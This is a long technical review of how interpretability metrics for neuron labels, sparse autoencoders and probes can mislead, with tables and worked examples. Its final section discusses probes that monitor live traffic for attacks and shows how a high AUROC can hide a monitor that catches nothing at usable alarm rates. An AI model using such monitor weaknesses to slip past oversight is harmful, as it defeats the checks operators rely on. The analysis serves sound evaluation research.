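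Evaluations that use generated pictures tend to have the opposite weakness, in that their metrics can't detect a neuron label that is too narrow. Some of the pictures they count as negatives contain the concept, so researchers choose metrics that are hardly affected by missing picture labels, and this makes the metrics insensitive to narrow neuron labels too.

### The effect of rare activation

The simulated neurons show why metrics fail. This table lists how much the score drops, on the 0-to-1 scale, when a perfect label is made twice as broad.

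| Metric | Neuron active on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correlation | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Accuracy | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

If $\gamma$ is the share of inputs that activate the neuron, balanced accuracy falls by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ does. The drop in AUROC shrinks similarly, but F1 falls by a third regardless of $\gamma$.

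Real neurons follow this pattern. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each class covers about 0.1% of the images. Balanced accuracy registered the extra labels for only about a quarter of the final-layer neurons in an ImageNet classifier. It registered them for all the bird-attribute detectors, whose attributes each appear in at least 5% of images.

However, balanced accuracy does drop by 0.0005, and it fails here only because the test requires a drop of 0.001. When the researchers reduced the requirement to 0.0001, its success rate on the ImageNet neurons rose from 23% to 99.8%, while recall's stayed at zero. Balanced accuracy therefore usually ranks a perfect label above one that is twice too broad. It becomes likely to rank a worse label higher when every candidate is flawed, because a label can then make up for the tiny penalty for being too broad by catching a few more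 active inputs. The researchers respond that balanced accuracy will fail any fixed requirement once a neuron activates rarely enough, and features of sparse autoencoders often activate very rarely.

Balanced accuracy fails to detect labels that are too broad when the neuron is treated as the ground truth, and labels that are too narrow when the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues fixed this by taking the harmonic mean of the two versions, as F1 does with precision and recall. The combined metric passed both simulated tests.

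### Picking the right label out of many

A metric may detect damage to a correct label but still be poor at finding that label among hundreds of others. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known, mostly from the final layers of classifiers, where training assigns each neuron a class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. They reported the result as an AUPRC over all the pairs, where a perfect score is 1 and random scoring gets close to 0.

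Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841) and F1 (0.814). AUROC scored 0.765, recall 0.672 and Spearman's correlation only 0.085. Metrics that use graded activations have an advantage in this test because yes-or-no metrics need a cut-off for "active", and no single cut-off suits every neuron.

How well a metric performs depends heavily on the candidate labels. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, recall scored 0.999, almost the same as correlation. When the researchers added 400 neurons and labels for broader categories, recall dropped to 0.083, because a broad label can cover all the inputs that activate a narrow neuron. Correlation dropped only to 0.940. Anyone who compared the metrics on the original classes alone would have concluded that recall works about as well as correlation.

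Passing the sanity tests didn't guarantee a better result. Balanced accuracy beat F1 on both GPT-2 models and both bird models, and its overall average (0.798) was only slightly lower than F1's. Correlation didn't always come first either, ranking second to AUPRC in the three settings where another model supplied the reference labels. Those settings may be more relevant, because researchers who study hidden neurons rarely have a dataset with perfect labels.

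The runner-up, cosine similarity, is seriously flawed because it depends on a neuron's average activation. In a hidden neuron, that average has no functional importance, since the next layer can absorb a constant shift, but when it is high, cosine similarity favors labels that fit almost everything. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the neurons in one bird model, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.899 to 0.044, and no other metric's score changed. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean.

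### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes these tests when the inputs are a representative sample, but much of the work on language models has sampled inputs differently. OpenAI's 2023 study scored labels on a mixture of text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons for this top-and-random sampling. Most neurons activate so rarely that a small random sample may contain hardly any activations. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and using the strongest excerpts lets researchers test the method as if that problem were solved.

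Oikarinen and colleagues reproduced the procedure with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. With this sample, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of real neurons, down from nearly 100%. Its score for finding the right label fell from 0.877 to 0.661, slightly below the score for recall.

A label's false positives can appear only in the random half of the sample. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of inputs and its label wrongly fits another 1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of these mistakes is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. In the simulation, the score fell in 22.6% of trials. For a neuron active on 0.1% of inputs, with a label that wrongly fits another 0.1%, the calculation gives 2.5% and the simulation 2.7%. In the other trials, the sample contains no evidence against the label, so no formula could detect the error.

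EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated labelling, describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall but low precision on this feature. Random text will reveal the low precision only if it contains "stop" in some other context.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that evaluators can oversample active inputs without biasing the result if they correct for the oversampling in the calculation. But 25 random inputs would still usually miss a rare mistake, so the random part of the sample also has to be much larger or better targeted.

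### High correlation and low F1

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for these mistakes directly. They took 300 of OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it.

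Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real labels contained information. But one neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence and not to "Thursday" in another.

Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can get high correlation scores. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random ones have about a 0.5% chance of including it, and when they don't, the label can get a perfect score. A test that draws its examples from the label would use "2001" half the time, giving a precision of 0.5.

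This accounts for low precision, but not for a recall of 0.50, since top-and-random sampling is supposed to be good at checking recall. The activation threshold probably explains much of the low recall. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's top excerpts contain only the strongest, and a label can describe a neuron's strongest activations well but miss most of the weak ones. OpenAI had said that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Its paper also credits a team member with noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

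The gap between 0.8 and 0.56 therefore can't be attributed to the switch from correlation to F1 alone, because at least the sample and the threshold also changed. Huang and colleagues also report that F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score across the 300 labels. This suggests that the score is useless for choosing among high-scoring labels. The sample contained no low-scoring labels, so the result is little evidence about whether a label that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

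### Autoencoders trained on planted features

Researchers also need to know which sparse autoencoder found the better features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They gave 16,384 features random directions in a 768-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of the few that were active. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. An autoencoder receives only the sums and has to recover the features.

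For real models, the usual measure of the autoencoder's success is reconstruction, or how much of the original activations it reproduces. With planted features, researchers can also compare the directions it learned with the true ones, and calculate an F1 score for whether its features are active at the right times.

These measures rank designs differently. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select their active features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the planted features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their features, had the best recovery but poor reconstruction. Packing the planted features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, improved Matching Pursuit's reconstruction but worsened its recovery. Choosing a design by reconstruction would favor one that exploits the overlap without learning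 the features.

The best autoencoder's F1 was about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The same probes had an accuracy of 0.9998 and an AUROC of 0.9999, so either of those metrics would have left almost no room for improvement.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the planted features to check benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard test suite for autoencoders. Three kinds of benchmark could be adapted:

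- Sparse probing trains a classifier for some concept on only a few of the autoencoder's features and measures its accuracy.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features most closely tied to one concept and measures whether the probe for that concept suffers more than probes for related concepts.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased probe and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features behind it are switched off.

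Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and used Spearman's correlation to compare each benchmark's ranking with the true ranking. The sparse probing figures below are for concepts that match a single planted feature.

| Benchmark | Features used or switched off | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with true F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
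| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing follows the true directions reasonably well. For concepts that combine several planted features, its correlation with the true directions rises from +0.48 when the classifier uses 1 feature to +0.68 with 4 and +0.87 with 16. But its scores can get too close to the maximum to distinguish between autoencoders. With 16 features, almost every autoencoder scored above 99% on single-feature concepts, although their match to the true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

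At its standard setting of 10 features, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though it otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 features switched off, better autoencoders tended to get worse SCR scores. TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 had no relation to the true directions. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

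The two ground-truth columns also disagree, so knowing the right answer doesn't remove the need to choose an agreement metric. TPP with 500 features looks fairly good against the true directions but harmful against the true F1, partly because an autoencoder with many features active at once can have accurate directions while its features activate too often, which lowers F1. Chanin has a lenient rule that accepts a benchmark if it follows either measure, so TPP's +0.60 would count in its favor. But Chanin distrusts TPP because it followed quality even more closely on features that the autoencoders had no room to represent, where a sound benchmark should show no relation.

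### One label for many features

A label may describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined the labels that human experts wrote for 722 features of two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" described 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among seven equally likely features.

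McCann argues that the usual scores can't reveal this problem, which the paper calls descriptive collision. A detection test checks a label against one feature at a time, regardless of how many other features have the same label, so "plural nouns" could score well on many of them. McCann's formal proof covers only features that activate on exactly the same texts, and such features always get equal scores.

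According to the experts' notes, some of the 101 features respond to plural nouns in algebra and others to plural nouns in scientific writing. The label "plural nouns" is too broad for these, and F1 or correlation on a fair sample of text should penalize it. Other features may respond to the same words in different layers of the model. Comparing the label with activations can't separate those, and McCann accepts that such repetition may be harmless. The paper counts shared labels but doesn't score them, so we don't know how many of the 101 features "plural nouns" would score well on. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared more often but didn't measure this.

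As a remedy, McCann proposes testing a label against the features most similar to its own. A judge would see two texts, one that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a neighbor, and use the label to tell them apart. A label that fitted both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it.

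A proposal that takes less work is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This could easily reverse a ranking, since a label that scores 0.95 and describes two features would drop to 0.475, below a unique label that scores 0.50. But the adjustment counts only exact matches. The same dataset has 19 features labelled "plural NPs" (noun phrases), which count as separate from "plural nouns", so a labelling system could avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

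### Features with no clean description

The final-layer neurons in these tests are unusually easy to describe because training assigns each one a class. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something that people have no word for. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, and that passing their sanity tests is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient. Their damage tests did include hidden neurons, but they had to choose a "correct" label for each and used the one with the highest IoU. This makes the near-perfect results of IoU and F1 on those neurons less impressive.

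Planted features are random directions with no meaning in words, so Chanin couldn't use them to test SAEBench's benchmark for automatic labels. They also fit the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that features are directions in activation space, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test. An autoencoder that fails on planted features is very unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related.

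A label's wording can also be unclear. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they removed ambiguous sentences from their test. With real features, a label's F1 can depend on how the evaluator reads it.

All of these metrics also compare a label only with the inputs that activate a feature, not with the feature's effect on the model. When Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a different input, they found no evidence that the model's output changed in the way the label implied. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the label "periods" would get the same score in both cases.

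## Scores from meaningless baselines and repeated runs

For most hidden neurons and SAE features, nobody knows the correct label, so researchers can't test a metric the way Oikarinen and colleagues did. They can still apply the metric to a baseline that can't be right, such as a scoring rule that ignores the label, and see what score the baseline gets. They can also score the same features twice and check whether the results agree.

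A high score for a meaningless baseline shows that the metric's values are inflated, but the metric may still rank candidates correctly. If every candidate's score is inflated by the same amount, the differences between candidates stay the same. The ranking can change only if some scores are inflated more than others.

### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For one copy they drew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of the original weight matrices. For another they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest. A third copy was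 the model before training. As a noise control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features of each autoencoder and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether the marked words in a passage fitted the label. On the largest model, the curves of recall against false positive rate overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the noise control was close to chance. Detection gave similar results, as did several measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer on small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

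The features help explain the high scores. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. In one randomised model, a feature in layer 24 activated on the word "tasks". Its label, which described nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, was too broad but roughly right. In the noise control, a word has no consistent activations, so there is little for a label to describe.

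These labels therefore deserve fairly high agreement scores, but a high score isn't evidence that the model had learned something interesting. To distinguish trained models from random ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained models the spread grew in later layers. Entropy can't replace the label score, though, because it was also high for the noise control. On the largest model, only the trained version had features with both a wide spread and a good label score.

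In one check by Heap and colleagues on the one-billion-parameter model, a very small autoencoder with only four features active at a time was clearly worse at reconstruction than the default design, but its label scores were similar. A researcher who looked only at label scores would have little reason to avoid the small autoencoder. The other results do not show that label scores rank autoencoders wrongly, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders miss what training adds.

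### Scoring labels without reading them

Chen tested how much of a fuzzing score someone could get without reading the label. Chen collected 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random GPT-2 small features from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores SAE features with their labels and test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B performed nearly all of the runs. A typical run had 20 passages that activated the feature and five that did not.

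The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91% of them. The ninth token is almost always marked in these passages and almost never in the others. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

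Balanced accuracy does protect against the cruder rule of always answering "yes". With 20 positives and five negatives, that rule would have an accuracy of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The ninth-token rule still scores well on balanced accuracy because it is nearly always right about both classes. Switching to F1 or kappa wouldn't help, because the fault is in the test items and any sensible metric gives a high score to correct answers.

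The stored runs don't record which tokens the pipeline marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code. In an activating passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, which can be worked out from the stored activations. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens at positions taken from a random number generator that restarts from the same seed each time. Chen had to infer which version of the code produced the runs, and the rebuilt positions depend on that inference. If the positions were random instead, the rule's balanced accuracy would fall to 0.880. The rule would still score higher than the language models' average, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

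A second rule avoids this uncertainty by counting the marks. The code puts an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating passages and 1.9 on activating ones. The rule answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the fixed number for non-activating passages. It scored 0.969 regardless of where the marks fell. Newer Neuronpedia runs on the model Gemma use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere. On these runs, the centre-token rule scored 0.552, close to chance, while the counting rule scored 0.981 and the language models 0.794.

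The language models may not have used either cue. When the centre token pointed to the wrong answer, they usually gave the right one, but there were only 16 such items per model. Their accuracy on a feature rose somewhat with the counting rule's accuracy, so Chen leaves open whether they used that cue.

Chen also ran a preregistered test of whether the position cue changes the ranking of features. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers, predicted activations for 49 features, first on Neuronpedia's centred snippets and then on natural text cut at random points. Its mean correlation with the real activations fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. But the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, while the snippet scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores the centre cue alone would produce. Under the preregistered rule, these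 results did not show that the cue harmed the ranking.

The test covered only one scorer and could easily have missed a modest effect. When Chen tried it on invented scores that mixed the cue with the natural-text scores, it detected no harm until the cue's weight reached 0.6. Jev was clearly using the labels, though, because shuffling them among features cut its score on natural text from 0.331 to 0.013.

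A similar problem affects the correlation scores in OpenAI's 2023 release, which come from a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. The files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. Chen found that predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gave a mean correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't shown the order of the excerpts, so it can't have done the same. But the result shows that a scorer can get a respectable correlation by recognising which excerpts are active, without identifying which tokens within them are responsible.

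This matters when comparing two scorers. On 400 of these neurons, with the same labels, Jev's mean Pearson correlation was 0.197 and GPT-4's was 0.160. About three quarters of Jev's lead came from differences between excerpts. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on Spearman's rank correlation, 0.083 to 0.074, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. This is the closest Chen's results come to a reversal, but it is weak evidence, since Spearman's correlation was also very poor at finding correct labels in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

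### Random labels for probes

Researchers who study probes met the same problem earlier. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that the probe could be right about "walk" simply by learning that this word gets the tag "verb". High accuracy would then reflect the probe's ability to memorise words and be only weak evidence of the model's grasp of grammar.

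Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a way to measure this. They gave each distinct word a random tag, used that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained a new probe to predict the random tags. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

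Selectivity can reverse a ranking because the control-task accuracy it subtracts, unlike a fixed baseline, can differ a lot between probes. As an invented example, suppose a large probe has 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task, while a simple probe has 96% and 71%. The large probe is one point more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the simple probe.

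The real results followed this pattern. Linear probes were about as accurate on parts of speech as multilayer probes, which are small neural networks, but were more selective. Probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on the second layer, but much less selective. A researcher asking where ELMo represents parts of speech would therefore get a different answer from each metric.

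Selectivity may not give the better answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is to memorise every word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words, so the task measures a rather narrow skill.

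*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new kind of probe that had 94.3% accuracy on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task. These scores would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. If the activations make it easy to tell which word is present, they also help with the control task, and subtracting control accuracy penalises the probe for information the model supplied.

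Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline check for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to AUROC. Its probes take a hidden state from one point in a model's written reasoning and predict whether transplanting that state will recover the answer. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is.

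The paper therefore uses two controls. The first gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which removes any link between a state and its outcome but leaves position informative. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than the second control, by averages of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Subtracting the first control would measure something different, so researchers who agree to report selectivity still have to choose which control to subtract.

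### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy measures only how well a probe performs at the end of training. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), also measured how much effort it took to reach that performance. In their setup, a sender has to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the model's activations. The message can be short if the activations make the labels easy to predict.

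In one version of the method, the sender divides the data into blocks. The first block contains $t_1$ labels, each one of $K$ classes, and the sender transmits them without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

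where $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those labels. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs many bits.

Suppose the first 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent at one bit each. If a probe on one layer's activations allows the rest to be sent at an average of 0.1 bits each, the total is 190 bits. If a probe on another layer learns more slowly and averages 0.5 bits, the total is 550 bits, even if both probes finish with the same accuracy. The second probe could also finish with slightly higher accuracy, in which case accuracy and total bits would rank the layers in opposite orders.

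Random word tags have a long description length, because a probe can't predict a word's tag until it has been trained on that word. A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, so memorising tags adds to the length there too. Voita and Titov used a multilayer probe with default settings that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. They argue that description length gives informative and stable results without tuning the probe. This is an advantage over selectivity, where a researcher can change the outcome by choosing a different size of probe.

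### Scoring the same features again

A metric may pass every baseline test and still give different scores on repeated runs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this by changing one part of the labelling process at a time. They used autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They scored labels by simulation (OpenAI's correlation between predicted and actual activations), detection and fuzzing (each summarised as an AUROC), and purity. Purity is the average precision, a form of AUPRC, when the feature's activation is used to pick out passages that fit the label.

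They varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. To see whether features kept their scores, they calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across conditions. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every condition. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

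| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Low agreement across corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for legal language could be easy to describe in one corpus and nearly absent from another. That reason doesn't apply to new draws from the same corpus. Yet redrawing ten random passages from a feature's 100 top-activating ones was enough to bring the ICC for simulation and purity to about zero.

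The zeros partly reflect shifts in the average score between draws, however. On Pythia, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. On Apertus they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The effects of separate random draws for each feature should almost cancel out in an average over more than 150 features. But the averages differ widely, and the draws rank in the same order on both models, so something probably affected all the features in a draw at once. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shift as disagreement, even if every feature keeps its place in the ranking.

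Overlap between the top-ranked features is better evidence of instability, because it doesn't change when all the scores rise or fall together. Two random sets of ten from the 239 Pythia features would share 0.4 features on average. Between draws, the overlap of the top ten was 0.8 times this chance level for simulation, 1.7 times for purity, 2.1 times for detection and 6.2 times for fuzzing. Even for fuzzing, that is only two or three shared features out of ten, so a researcher who wanted the ten best-described features would get a mostly new list with each draw. When only the wording of the label changed, the top tens for detection shared about nine features.

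For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced almost identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while the detection score stayed at exactly 0.65. The paper attributes the instability to the test passages, not the labels. The detection score is steady partly because it is coarse. It uses about 20 yes-or-no verdicts per feature, and the scores in the paper's worked examples are all multiples of 0.05. Many features must therefore tie, so which ones make a top ten is partly arbitrary.

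### Autoencoder designs that change places

Researchers often use label scores to compare autoencoder designs. van der Ben and colleagues estimated that the design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in scores, except for detection on Apertus, where the share was 15% in their table and 11% in their text. The other choices they varied accounted for the rest. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers with different pipelines, but a weaker reason to distrust a comparison within one paper, where both designs go through the same pipeline and a shift that affects them equally cancels out.

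They also compared Matryoshka autoencoders with two other designs, keeping everything else fixed. The standard design penalises the total activation, and BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in a batch. These are the mean scores:

| Model and design | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.546 | 0.622 |
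| Pythia, standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
| Apertus, BatchTopK | 0.508 | 0.700 | 0.523 | 0.623 |
| Apertus, Matryoshka | 0.675 | 0.619 | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| Apertus, standard | 0.637 | 0.618 | 0.527 | 0.554 |

On Pythia, Matryoshka comes last on simulation and first on detection. On Apertus, BatchTopK comes last on simulation and first on both detection and purity. A paper that reported only one metric could recommend a design that comes last on another.

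The differences on Pythia are modest. Matryoshka trails the standard design by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, and its lead on detection works out to about 0.2. The gaps look larger on Apertus, where the reported means and standard deviations imply that BatchTopK trails Matryoshka by about half a standard deviation on simulation and leads it by about 0.7 on detection. The paper, however, describes all the Apertus differences as small.

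But the Apertus result may have little to do with the designs. In the experiment on labelling models, the same BatchTopK autoencoder, with the same corpus and labelling model, averaged 0.672 on simulation and 0.617 on detection, almost exactly Matryoshka's scores in the table. Some difference between the two experiments evidently lowered the simulation score and raised the detection score, and it could account for the whole gap between the designs.

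The metrics therefore gave opposite rankings on the available data, but showing that the reversal is stable would require repeated draws for each design. Simulation and detection also give the scoring model different tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the formulas alone.

### Two ways to average F1

Changing only how a metric is averaged produces a clearer reversal. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried to make features easier to interpret by forcing every activation to be either 0 or 1, because many features are clear when they activate strongly but confusing when they activate weakly. They applied this to autoencoders and to transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a model component's output from its input.

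To compare binary and continuous versions, they labelled 100 features in each of four layers and calculated an F1 score for each feature. They then took an unweighted average of the scores, which counts every feature equally, and a frequency-weighted average, which weights each feature by how often it activates.

On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on unweighted fuzzing F1 in every layer and at every sparsity tested. With frequency weighting, the binary ones were often worse, because they had more features that activated extremely often, and these features tended to have poor labels. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature activated on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature activated on more than 10%.

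A few such features are enough to reverse the order. Suppose a binary transcoder has nine features with an F1 of 0.9, each active on 1% of tokens, and one with an F1 of 0.4, active on 50%. Its unweighted mean is 0.85, but its weighted mean is 0.48. A continuous transcoder whose features all score 0.8 would have a slightly lower unweighted mean but a much higher weighted mean.

The unweighted average estimates how well a label describes a randomly chosen feature, which is useful to someone browsing a list of features. The weighted average estimates how well the labels describe a randomly chosen activation, which matters more to someone explaining what the model is doing on a given text. Quirke and colleagues emphasized the second use. They also found that the binary versions reconstructed activations less well, and they do not recommend those versions for most purposes.

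The reversal did not carry over to a larger model. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary transcoder stayed ahead on both averages:

| F1 on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, frequency-weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, frequency-weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

On the larger model, weighting cut the binary transcoder's lead on detection from 0.17 to 0.03 but did not remove it. These figures come from a single training run, while the smaller model's results are averaged over three. The evidence for a reversal on the smaller model is therefore stronger than the evidence against one on the larger model.

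Frequency weighting doesn't fix another problem with these scores. The researchers chose F1 because features are usually inactive, but they calculated it on test sets in which half the passages activated the feature. At a given recall and false positive rate, F1 falls as the feature becomes rarer. A recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 would give an F1 of 0.84 on such a test set, but only 0.02 on text where one passage in a thousand activates the feature.

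## Probe rankings and alarm thresholds

A probe that monitors live traffic runs at a single threshold, but most papers on probes report AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than operators could handle.

### The low end of the curve

AUROC is a probe's recall averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator who can tolerate alarms on 1% of harmless requests uses only the first hundredth of that range. A probe could detect no harmful requests in that part of the range and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

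Suppose two probes score 1,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks. Probe P gives its 20 highest scores to harmless requests and the next 100 to the attacks. Every attack outscores 980 harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows ten false alarms catches no attacks. Probe Q gives its 80 highest scores to attacks and scatters the other 20 attacks at random among the harmless requests. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, but it catches 80 attacks before its first false alarm. Probe P is the better alarm only if the operator can accept at least 20 false alarms, which is enough for it to catch all 100 attacks.

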